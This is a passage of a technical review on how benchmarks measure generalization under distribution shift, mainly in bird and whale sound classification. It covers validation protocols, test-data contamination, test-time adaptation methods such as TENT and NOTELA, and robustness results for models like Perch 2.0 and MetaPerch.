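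The whale study shows how much the two kinds of certainty can differ. Jean-Labadye and colleagues divided the data into five parts for repeated training and testing, and used these parts as the units in their statistical tests. The differences between the four models were highly significant, but all the recordings came from one moored recorder near the Kerguelen Plateau in the Southern Ocean. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the same model would come first at another mooring.

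For a benchmark with many sites, researchers can estimate a score's uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole sites at random with replacement and recalculating the score. To compare two models, they should first calculate the difference between the models' scores at each site, since a noisy site is likely to lower both. iWildCam has 48 test cameras, which is enough for a useful estimate. Camelyon17 has one test hospital, so researchers can't use its thousands of images to estimate how much accuracy varies between new hospitals.

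## What may a model see before it is tested?

A benchmark's scores measure different things depending on which data a model may use before testing. If a model may train on labelled clips from the test forest, the forest's recorder is no longer new to it. If it has already learned to recognize a Hawaiian bird from another archive's recordings, a search for that bird doesn't test few-shot learning. Designers have to set rules for the use of labelled examples of the new classes, unlabelled data from the new setting, and validation data for choosing between versions of a model. They also have to consider pretraining, the general training a model receives before anyone adapts it to the task.

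### A few labelled examples

Researchers usually test few-shot learning with N-way, K-shot tasks. They pick N classes that were absent from training, give the model K labelled examples of each, and have it sort further examples into those N classes. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) uses five classes with one or five examples each and reports average accuracy over 600 tasks, where guessing would score 20%.

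Accuracy depends heavily on N, the number of classes in a task. Suppose the right class outscores any one wrong class 90% of the time, independently of the others. The model is then right in 0.9⁴ = 66% of 5-way tasks but only 0.9¹⁹ = 14% of 20-way tasks. A short list of classes also gives the model information that an ecologist rarely has, since an ecologist rarely knows that a sound must come from one of five species. BIRB provides exemplars of one bird and no list of alternatives, so any other sound in the recordings is a possible false match.

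In 2020, Guo and colleagues published a benchmark in which the new classes come from different kinds of images than the training classes. Models train on miniImageNet, a small set of everyday photographs, and then receive few-shot tasks from four other datasets. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, describes how these datasets differ from the training photographs. Pictures of diseased crops are specialized but otherwise ordinary photographs. Satellite images lack perspective, and chest X-rays lack perspective, colour and natural scenery. The fourth dataset shows skin lesions.

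*Florence* (2021) tests an image model pretrained on web-scale data. With five examples per class, the model was 97.7% accurate on crops, 90.0% on satellite images, 57.1% on skin lesions and 29.3% on X-rays. With 50 examples per class, its accuracy on X-rays rose to only 42.8%.

Florence averaged 68.5% with five examples, and the winner of a 2020 competition on the same benchmark averaged 68.0%. These scores measure different things. Florence relied on much broader pretraining, while the winner combined several models and used transductive learning, which means that it drew on the unlabelled test images as a group.

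*Meta-Dataset* (2019), which combines many image datasets and varies the number of classes and examples from task to task, deliberately introduced class imbalance, so Hamer and colleagues' complaint that such benchmarks leave it out is too broad. But the imbalance in *Meta-Dataset* is only among the few labelled examples in a task, while BIRB's also affects the archive a model learns from and the recordings it searches.

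Their stronger complaint is that these benchmarks assume new classes are absent from training, when a "new" bird may occur there rarely or without a label. A designer can remove every recording that lists a species, but finding the unlabeled occurrences would require someone to listen to more than 10,000 hours of audio.

### Unlabelled recordings from the new site

A recorder that has run for a month has produced about 700 hours of audio without labels. Whether a model may learn from such data separates several research settings, which Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, distinguish as follows:

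| Setting | From the original data | From the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labelled examples | Nothing |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
| Source-free adaptation | Only the trained model | Unlabelled examples |
| Test-time adaptation | Only the trained model | The unlabelled test examples themselves |

Source-free adaptation suits users who can download a model but can't obtain its training data, perhaps because of privacy or cost. Boudiaf and colleagues study it with a classifier trained on Xeno-Canto. They let each method adapt to 75% of a soundscape collection and score it on the other 25%. This measures how well the model would do on further recordings from a site it has already adapted to, rather than at a new site.

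Unlabelled data from the new site can be very informative, and methods for estimating the new class proportions need nothing else from that site. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same data. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* compares its method, which uses unlabelled images from the new domain, with few-shot methods that don't. It also includes a comparison with a baseline that learns from the same unlabelled images, which is more informative about the method itself.

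*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls domain generalization the best approximation to real prediction problems. This is plausible for a driverless car, which has to react to an unfamiliar road at once. It fits wildlife monitoring less well, because ecologists often analyse recordings weeks after collecting them. A benchmark that doesn't let a model see unlabelled test recordings is therefore stricter than their work requires.

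### Choosing settings without the answers

Every training method has settings, such as how fast the model learns and when training stops. Researchers try several versions and keep the one with the best validation score. If they use the test data for this, the reported score is too high, partly through luck. Suppose 20 versions are all truly 70% accurate, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will then score about 73.7% on average. A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but the choice still depends on labels from the new setting, and the eventual user is assumed not to have those labels.

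Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package for comparing methods under identical conditions, to find out how much this matters. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven datasets, and chose each method's settings in three ways. The table shows accuracy for standard training and for IRM, the method introduced with Colored MNIST. In the camera-trap dataset, each location is a domain.

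| Source of validation data | Standard training, seven datasets | Standard training, camera traps | Standard training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8% | 46.2% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats standard training by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST if researchers choose its settings using the test domain, but it has no advantage if they use the training domains. Colour predicts the label better than digit shape in the training domains, so validation images from those domains favour a model that relies on colour, and such a model does poorly on the test domain.

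On camera traps, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard training scored 5.5 points higher when they chose settings on the test location instead of the training domains. The nine methods differed by only 3.2 points when settings were chosen on the training domains. A paper that tuned on the test location without reporting it could therefore appear to have a better method than all nine. With either way of choosing settings, no method beat the average for standard training by more than one point.

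Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They accept tuning on the test domain only as a clearly labelled extra, with no early stopping and at most 20 checks of the validation score per method.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the exercise for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They chose settings on the training domains and describe the gains over standard training as marginal. That is a little harsh, since the best method gained 5.1 points on kitchen videos with sound and 8.3 points on motor faults. But the method that did best on those videos came last on motor faults. Choosing the best method for each dataset after seeing the test scores is another way of tuning on the test domain.

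Even under DomainBed's rules, researchers can use earlier experiments on the same test data to narrow the range of settings they search. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommend judging each trained model on several test domains at once. When the same settings had to be used for three domains, the advantage of tuning on test data fell by 35% to 79%.

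### A separate validation region

BIRB reserves its Pennsylvania recordings for choosing hyperparameters, and Boudiaf and colleagues likewise hold out one audio domain and one image domain. This keeps the test labels from influencing the choice, but it assumes that hyperparameters that work in Pennsylvania also work in test regions such as Peru.

In BirdSet's results for Pennsylvania, EfficientNet had a higher class mean average precision than Perch (0.35 compared with 0.30). Across the seven test regions, Perch scored higher (0.36 compared with 0.32). Choosing between the two models by their Pennsylvania scores on this measure would therefore have selected the one that did worse across the test regions.

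Tuning on Pennsylvania also uses labelled soundscapes, so the test no longer measures generalization from focal recordings alone. Some designs can't use a validation region. Rauch and colleagues couldn't use Pennsylvania for the models that covered only one region's species, so they held back 20% of the focal training recordings. Those recordings can't show which version works best with a distant microphone. One-shot tasks have a similar problem. *Dynamic Distillation Network for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Recognition with Unlabeled Data* (2021) had no proper validation set for its satellite images and X-rays, and used everyday photographs instead.

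More validation sets help if they stay separate from the test data. *Perch 2.0* used 19 validation datasets that covered new recorders, call types and animals other than birds, but some came from BEANS, on which it also reports final results. The paper points out that a rival model, BirdMAE, was tuned on the High Sierra Nevada recordings, which are part of BirdSet's test data.

### When the test is already in the training data

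BIRB's held-out birds are new only to models trained under its rules. Perch 2.0 was trained on about 896,000 recordings from Xeno-Canto and 572,000 from iNaturalist, another public archive. It covers 14,597 species, so few of the held-out birds are likely to be new to it.

Test recordings can leak into training data too. BIRB's test soundscapes became public after the BirdCLEF competitions used them, so anyone can now train on them. Rauch and colleagues left BirdNET, a leading bird classifier, out of their comparison because its training data might have included test recordings. This was a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't compare BirdNET with the other models.

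It is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a benchmark's test questions. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) checked 12 pairs of models and benchmarks, partly by testing whether the questions were more predictable to a model in their published order than in a shuffled one. Two pairs showed signs of possible contamination. For one of them, the paper attributes the result to the benchmark's grouping of questions by microscope slide, which could make the published order easier to predict even for a model that had never seen it.

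Overlap can mean copies of the test images or other images of the same kind. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, cite evidence on both. CLIP is trained on captioned web images, and close similarity between individual training and test images explained less of its robustness than researchers had expected. But when researchers removed all drawings, paintings and other non-natural images from its training data, CLIP was about as fragile as models trained on ImageNet.

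Kempf and colleagues then trained their own CLIP models on chosen mixtures of styles and tested all of them on sketches of the same classes:

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
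| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety alone added 10.6 points, so the models generalized to a style they had never seen. The other 14.2 points came only when the training data included sketches, some of them of the tested classes. By this measure, direct exposure explains a little over half of the total gain. That share may not hold for web-scale models, which learn from far more images.

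The 28.1% is a reason for caution about benchmarks that mix familiar and new classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to assume that every sketch shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. A model trained on soundscapes of some birds but not others might learn a similar false assumption.

Other evidence suggests that large models do best on familiar kinds of data. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP on videos of actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, without training it on the task. It was 91.1% accurate, while the best model trained for the task with video and sound reached 71.0%. On kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, the best of five general models reached 39.7%, while a model with standard training reached 59.8%. Familiarity is a likely reason for the different results, though similar kitchen actions may also be harder to tell apart for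 a model that hasn't been trained on them.

### Can designers make a test new again?

The cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without the chosen classes or styles, as BIRB and Kempf et al. both do. This requires control of the training data and is too expensive for the largest models.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried a less demanding substitute. They trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, by making its embeddings of those images indistinguishable from embeddings of random noise. Accuracy was 14.0 points lower on clip art and 11.7 lower on sketches than for a version given the same extra training without the forgetting. It was also 4.2 points lower on average across 33 other datasets, so the procedure harmed performance beyond DomainNet. A model that can't tell a sketch from noise may also classify sketches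 less accurately than one that has never seen a sketch. These drops are therefore a poor estimate of how much CLIP's accuracy depended on exposure to such images.

Another approach is to search the training data and test the model only on what is missing. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) uses combinations of concepts that never occur together in the pretraining data but do in real benchmarks. This approach needs no retraining, but it works only if the developer has published the training data.

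Newly collected recordings can't have been copied into a model's training data, but the model may have trained on other recordings of the same species. Perch 2.0, for example, would probably recognize many of the birds in a soundscape recorded in Hawai'i next year. Keeping test data private protects the answers for longer, but each score the organizers return reveals a little about them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to reported scores as one defence. Excluding the test species from training remains the better remedy for tests of few-shot learning, while new recordings are better for testing a change of site or recorder.

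### Frozen or fine-tuned?

The same pretrained network can also score differently depending on how much of it a benchmark allows researchers to change. They may have to freeze the network and train only a small classifier, called a probe, on its embeddings, or they may be allowed to fine-tune the network itself. Perch 2.0's developers froze the network for all their tests because many ecologists have little computing power and few labels. A benchmark meant for such users should also require a frozen network.

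Fine-tuning a model instead of training a probe on the frozen network can affect some measures and not others. On BirdSet, BirdMAE had a top-1 accuracy of 0.60 with fine-tuning and 0.52 with a probe, but its ROC-AUC was 0.89 with both.

A frozen network's score still depends on the probe used with it. On BEANS's detection tasks, Perch 2.0 had a mean average precision of 0.42 with a linear probe and 0.50 with a probe that compares parts of a recording with learned examples. The linear probe uses an embedding averaged over the whole clip, while the other keeps some detail about when and at what pitch each sound occurs. A benchmark therefore needs to fix the probe as well as the network.

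Yu and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned networks to look for overlap between the pretraining and test data. A frozen network depends more on its pretraining, while a fine-tuned one makes more use of the benchmark's own training data. Using a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, they found that freezing was as good as fine-tuning when the test images were photographs (97.7% frozen, 97.4% fine-tuned) but far worse when they were sketches (45.9% frozen, 77.1% fine-tuned). They took this as evidence that ImageNet had already given the network information about the test photographs.

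Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using pretraining without labels. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, freezing the network after ordinary pretraining scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning it. With one kind of label-free pretraining, freezing scored 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. They see this reversal as a sign of less leakage. But both scores fell, so the new starting network may also simply have been worse.

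## Do methods that handle single shifts also handle combined ones?

Researchers disagree. Hamer and colleagues warn that methods developed for one aspect of generalization "may not compose well" into a solution for real data. Jeon and colleagues applied up to three shifts at once to labelled images and found that methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even when designed for only one.

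Jeon and colleagues and Hamer and colleagues could both be right, because Jeon's group tested each method alone, while Hamer's group worries about combining methods, such as one for a new recorder and one for a new mix of species. Few studies test such combinations. Garg and colleagues added corrections for class proportions to methods that adapt to new inputs, and the combination usually did better than adaptation alone.

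The evidence from Jeon and colleagues also favors general improvements in training over specialized methods. On their constructed datasets, a small network called ResNet18 averaged 62.4% accuracy. Training on randomly altered copies of the images (augmentation) raised this to 69.8%, and starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised it to 81.5%. With the same pretraining, methods designed to remove misleading correlations averaged only 77.8%. On iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, augmentation raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.3% in pretrained networks but lowered it from 53.9% to 51.2% in networks trained from scratch.

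### From artificial shifts to natural ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found little transfer of robustness between kinds of shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including corrupted images, newly collected photographs and video frames.

More accurate models usually do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues first worked out how well a standard model should do. If β(a) is the expected accuracy on the shifted test for a standard model with ordinary accuracy a, the effective robustness of model f is

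ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Suppose standard models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 64% on a new set of photographs. A model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the new set then has an effective robustness of 2 points. But a method can raise effective robustness by lowering ImageNet accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is how much adding a method to a model changes its accuracy on the shifted data.

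Results for adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, show why both effective and relative robustness matter. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they did better than other models with equally low accuracy on unshifted images. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning they did worse than the same kind of network with ordinary training.

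Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial shifts transferred little or not at all to natural ones in many cases. Training on larger and more varied data was the main approach that helped with natural shifts, but the gains were small. On newly collected images, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. More data did not always help, as a network trained on 300 million images had −0.2.

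CLIP then appeared to do much better. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP has high effective robustness on natural shifts. It rules out training set size as the cause, because training on a random subset of the same data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. The kinds of image in the training data do matter. Kempf and colleagues found this for sketches, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a similar effect for artistic renditions.

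*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) questions whether CLIP had any robustness advantage. The usual baseline uses only ImageNet as the familiar test set, although CLIP was trained on other data. When the baseline included several familiar test sets, CLIP showed no gain in effective robustness. Its high accuracy on new images is still useful, but it may come from the breadth of its training data rather than from a special ability to handle shifts.

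More recent work is more favourable to artificial tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models that label the parts of street scenes and found that average performance on artificial corruptions correlated strongly with performance in real bad weather and poor light. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but only a weak correlation for artificial fog or brightness alone. The correlation may exist simply because better models do better on both tests, which is the problem that effective robustness tries to remove. The results also come only from street scenes, where the natural changes closely resemble the artificial ones.

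### Adaptation methods from vision on soundscapes

Boudiaf and colleagues tested whether methods that succeed on image benchmarks also work when the recorder, surroundings and species mix change together. They started with a classifier trained on 10,932 species from Xeno-Canto, used each method to adapt it to 75% of a region's soundscape clips without labels, and tested it on the rest. They chose the settings for each method by running about 200 experiments on the High Sierra Nevada recordings, then tested on six other regions.

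The methods included:

- **AdaBN**, which recalculates the network's internal averages from the new data.
- **TENT**, which adjusts a small part of the network to make its predictions more confident.
- **Pseudo-labelling**, which trains the model on its own most likely answers.
- **Dropout student**, which also trains the model on its own answers, but randomly switches off parts of the network as it learns.
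- **NOTELA**, the researchers' own method, which adds information from similar clips.

The table shows mean average precision as a percentage. Here it measures how high the correct species rank for each clip.

| Method | Sierra Nevada | Pennsylvania | Hawai'i | Caples (California) | New York State | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.2 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 46.6 |
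| AdaBN | 47.0 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| TENT | 50.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 43.7 | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 62.8 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 54.0 | 38.6 | 47.6 |
| Dropout student | 60.5 | 49.2 | 62.8 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
| NOTELA | 66.0 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 |

AdaBN and TENT made the classifier worse in every region, though both had helped on images. For example, TENT raised accuracy from 23.2% to 28.8% on a set of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Pseudo-labelling gained 8.2 points in the region used to choose its settings but lost 23.8 points in Hawai'i.

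### Why low confidence defeats entropy minimization

TENT works by minimizing entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A soundscape classifier gives each species its own probability p, and the entropy of that yes-or-no prediction is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so minimizing it pushes each probability towards the nearer end. This helps if the classifier gives a singing warbler a probability of 0.8. But Boudiaf and colleagues found that the classifier was much less confident on soundscapes. If it gives a faint warbler a probability of 0.2, minimizing entropy pushes that probability down. Moving from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.20, which is an improvement by TENT's measure. When this happens for every species, the classifier predicts that no clip contains any bird.

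An ordinary image classifier can't fail in quite this way, because its class probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering one raises at least one other.

To find out how much this difference mattered, Boudiaf and colleagues removed every recording with more than one bird annotation and made the classifier choose a single species. Pseudo-labelling then beat the unadapted classifier in all six regions, raising accuracy in Pennsylvania from 51.4% to 93.1%. TENT now helped in two regions but still failed badly in the other four, lowering accuracy in New York State from 33.5% to 5.4%. The possibility of several birds per clip therefore explains only part of the problem.

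Boudiaf and colleagues could not determine the other causes, but they suggest class imbalance, the severity of the shifts and the variety of sounds that one species makes. Some methods also assume certain class proportions. NRC, for example, favours equal use of all classes, which is a poor fit for a forest with a few dominant species.

These results are good evidence that success on image benchmarks may not carry over to soundscapes. They are weaker evidence that combining shifts causes the failures, because the experiment never adds the shifts one at a time. Pseudo-labelling also failed on a task with no audio, where accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects fell from 21.7% to 2.0%. Boudiaf's four co-authors also worked on BIRB, so the study isn't fully independent support for BIRB's argument.

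### What NOTELA adds

NOTELA relies on the idea that a network's embeddings may still be useful when its predictions are uncertain. If a faint warbler clip has an embedding close to those of several clear warbler clips, the network's predictions for the clear clips can help label the faint one.

The method alternates between two steps. It first gives each clip a set of soft labels, which are probabilities instead of firm answers. Then it trains the network to reproduce those labels with parts of the network randomly switched off. The soft label for clip i is

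yᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/α) × exp[ (λ/α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ ]

Here pᵢ holds the current probabilities that a species is present and absent, and α controls how soft the labels are. The weights wᵢⱼ are positive only for pairs of clips that are among each other's nearest neighbours, and λ sets how much the neighbours count.

In an invented example, a clip has a 0.2 probability of containing a warbler, while its neighbours average 0.8. With α = 1 and λ = 3, the score for "present" is 0.2 × e^2.4 = 2.20, and the score for "absent" is 0.8 × e^0.6 = 1.46. Dividing the first score by the total gives a new label of 0.60, whereas entropy minimization would have pushed the clip's probability towards zero.

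NOTELA had the highest mean average precision in all six regions. Its gains were smaller when averaged over species (about 4 points compared with 10), so common species may account for much of the improvement. It also did well on images, although SHOT, another existing method, beat it on a test that moves from computer-generated to real images (76.1% compared with 72.1%).

Boudiaf and colleagues tested NOTELA on the High Sierra Nevada recordings with each part removed. The full method scored 78.1, compared with 63.8 without adaptation. Removing dropout lowered the score to 61.3, while removing the neighbour term lowered it only to 77.0. The neighbour term seems to matter more for stability. Several other methods improved at first and then got worse as adaptation continued, and a user without labels would not know when to stop.

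### What has improved since 2023

Bird classifiers now handle soundscapes much better than they did when BIRB appeared. The table gives average ROC-AUC and class mean average precision (cmAP) on BirdSet, whose test data include no new species.

| Model | ROC-AUC | cmAP |
|---|---|---|
| Perch 1.0 | 0.839 | 0.356 |
| BirdMAE | 0.886 | 0.440 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.896 | 0.424 |
| Perch 2.0 | 0.908 | 0.431 |
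| MetaPerch's baseline | 0.891 | 0.432 |
| MetaPerch | 0.906 | 0.438 |

Between the two versions of Perch, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by 43%, from 16.1% to 9.2%, but the gap to a perfect cmAP shrank by only 12%. An ecologist checking a ranked list from the top would therefore still find many false matches for a typical species.

Most of the changes described in *Perch 2.0* are general. The network grew from 7.8 million parameters to 12 million, and its training data expanded to include other animals. The developers trained it on overlaid recordings, often two to five at once, and had it identify which original recording each clip came from. These steps brought ROC-AUC to 0.902. A second phase, in which one part of the model learned from another part's predictions, added another 0.006.

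Except for overlaying recordings, which resembles a busy soundscape, none of these changes targets a particular shift. This fits Jeon and colleagues' finding that broad improvements in training carry over. The developers also tried training without species labels, which has worked well for images, but it did not consistently beat training with labels. They suggest that the fine distinctions between species make bird labels unusually informative, so the result may not apply to other fields.

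### Do MetaPerch's gains survive both shifts?

Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer (2026), in *METAPERCH*, tried to get more out of the same recordings by using the information that volunteers upload with them. Their model learns to predict the location, the season and the background species as well as the main species. Its training loss is

L = L(species) + Σₘ wₘ L(m)

where m runs over the three extra tasks and wₘ is the weight of each. If a recording lacks one of these details, that task adds nothing to the loss. Users don't need to supply any of this information when they run the model.

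The location and season tasks should train the network to use surrounding sounds, and listing background species should help it recognize faint birds. The baseline was a simpler version of Perch 2.0, without the second training phase or the task of identifying the original recording. On BirdSet, adding the extra tasks raised ROC-AUC from 0.891 to 0.906.

The gain was 0.045 in Peru and 0.026 in Hawai'i, but averaged 0.006 in North America and Europe. Chasmai and colleagues suggest that the extra information helps most in regions with little training data. But the gain was also only 0.006 for recordings from Colombia and Costa Rica, which they also count as under-represented. The baseline already scored 0.942 there, so differences in room for improvement may explain the pattern just as well as a shortage of data.

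Chasmai and colleagues also used BEANS to test animals and sounds that were absent or rare in training. Average accuracy rose by 0.016 on focal recordings, and average precision rose by 0.006 on soundscapes, where both the species and the recording conditions change. They suspect that the benefit shrinks when the two shifts occur together.

This comparison is weak evidence for that suspicion, because accuracy and average precision are different measures and the two groups of tests contain different animals. Among the soundscapes, scores rose by 0.009 and 0.019 on two bird collections and by 0.013 on frogs, but fell by 0.019 on gibbons. The kind of animal could matter as much as the combination of shifts.

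Chasmai and colleagues ran a better test by copying part of BIRB's design. They removed every species in the Hawaiian, Colombian and Costa Rican recordings from the training data and retrained both models. They then gave each model a few labelled examples of the missing species and tested it on focal recordings and soundscapes. MetaPerch beat the baseline on both when it had few examples. With more, it fell behind on focal recordings but not on soundscapes. In this test, its advantage held up to a larger number of examples when both species and recording type changed than when only species changed, which is the opposite of what they suspected from BEANS.

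The experiments also hint that gains from different training tasks may not add up. On WABAD, a worldwide collection of soundscapes with 1,192 bird species, adding only the task of predicting background species raised ROC-AUC by 0.019, while adding all three of MetaPerch's tasks raised it by 0.018 over the same baseline. The network may learn much the same thing from each task. Chasmai and colleagues left out Perch 2.0's task of identifying the original recording partly because they thought it might implicitly teach similar information. They did not test that task together with theirs, so it is unknown whether MetaPerch's gains would add to Perch 2.0's.

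Selecting the version of a model with the best score on a mixture of validation tasks can still lead to the wrong choice. The version Chasmai and colleagues selected this way reached 0.946 on WABAD, while the version in the middle of the validation ranking reached 0.952. That difference is a third of MetaPerch's gain over the baseline.

### Training against small changes and noise

Adversarial training has had better results on bird sounds than Taori and colleagues found on video frames. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, looked for the small change δ to a spectrogram that most increases the classifier's loss:

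max L(f(x + δ), y), where no value in δ is larger than ε

The researchers then trained the classifier to do well on both the original and the altered spectrogram. Across BirdSet's seven test regions, average cmAP rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet and from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt. AudioProtoPNet gained 0.07 in both Peru and New York State but nothing in Hawai'i. It gained 0.10 on the Pennsylvania recordings, which the researchers had used to choose ε, so results from that region alone would have overstated the improvement.

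An artificial change to the input therefore helped with a natural combination of shifts. The gains tended to be larger where the training and test recordings differed more, but seven regions are too few to be confident of that pattern. Heinrich and colleagues caution that the benefits may not carry over to other kinds of audio, such as the sounds of faulty machines.

Varying the noise in training has had more mixed results under water. In their whale study, which covers a single site, Jean-Labadye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' frozen embeddings. The training sets were equal in size and differed only in how clearly the calls stood out from the background. These are the average precision scores for the best of the four models:

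| Training calls | Tested on faint calls | Tested on clear calls | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.094 | 0.421 | 0.200 |
| Mixture | 0.105 | 0.382 | 0.195 |

Training on the mixture slightly improved performance on faint calls but hurt it on clear ones, and it did not improve the overall result. Average precision varied more with the clarity of the test calls (by 0.139) than with the choice of model (by 0.062). Perch 2.0 scored 0.061 below the best model, so its high rank on BirdSet did not carry over to whales.

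The scores were low even though the classifiers had trained on labelled calls from the same recorder. Labelling errors may partly explain the low scores, since a preliminary check found probable faint calls that the annotators had missed.

### When a second shift removes the advantage

Some of the most direct evidence for Hamer and colleagues' concern comes from research on data other than bird sounds. In their study of models that combine several inputs, Dong and colleagues also compared nine methods under a second shift. For the action videos, they trained models on two of three groups (people, animals and cartoon characters) and tested them on the third, with blur added to the test videos or wind noise to the sound.

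Blur lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points and changed the ranking of the methods. SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh. Its original high rank probably wasn't due to chance, because it had placed first or second in all three repeats of the original test. The methods that handled blur best are all designed to keep one type of input from dominating the others, so a method's design can matter more once a second shift appears.

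The change was larger for a task that identifies motor faults from vibration and sound. Models trained at one operating speed and were tested at another:

| Method | New speed | New speed and added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| MBCD, the best method at the new speed | 63.3% | 17.2% |

MBCD's 18-point lead almost disappeared when the researchers added noise. But all nine methods fell below 28%, so the noise may have been too strong for any of them to show an advantage. Testing several milder noise levels would show whether MBCD loses its lead as soon as a second shift appears or only when the signal is nearly gone.
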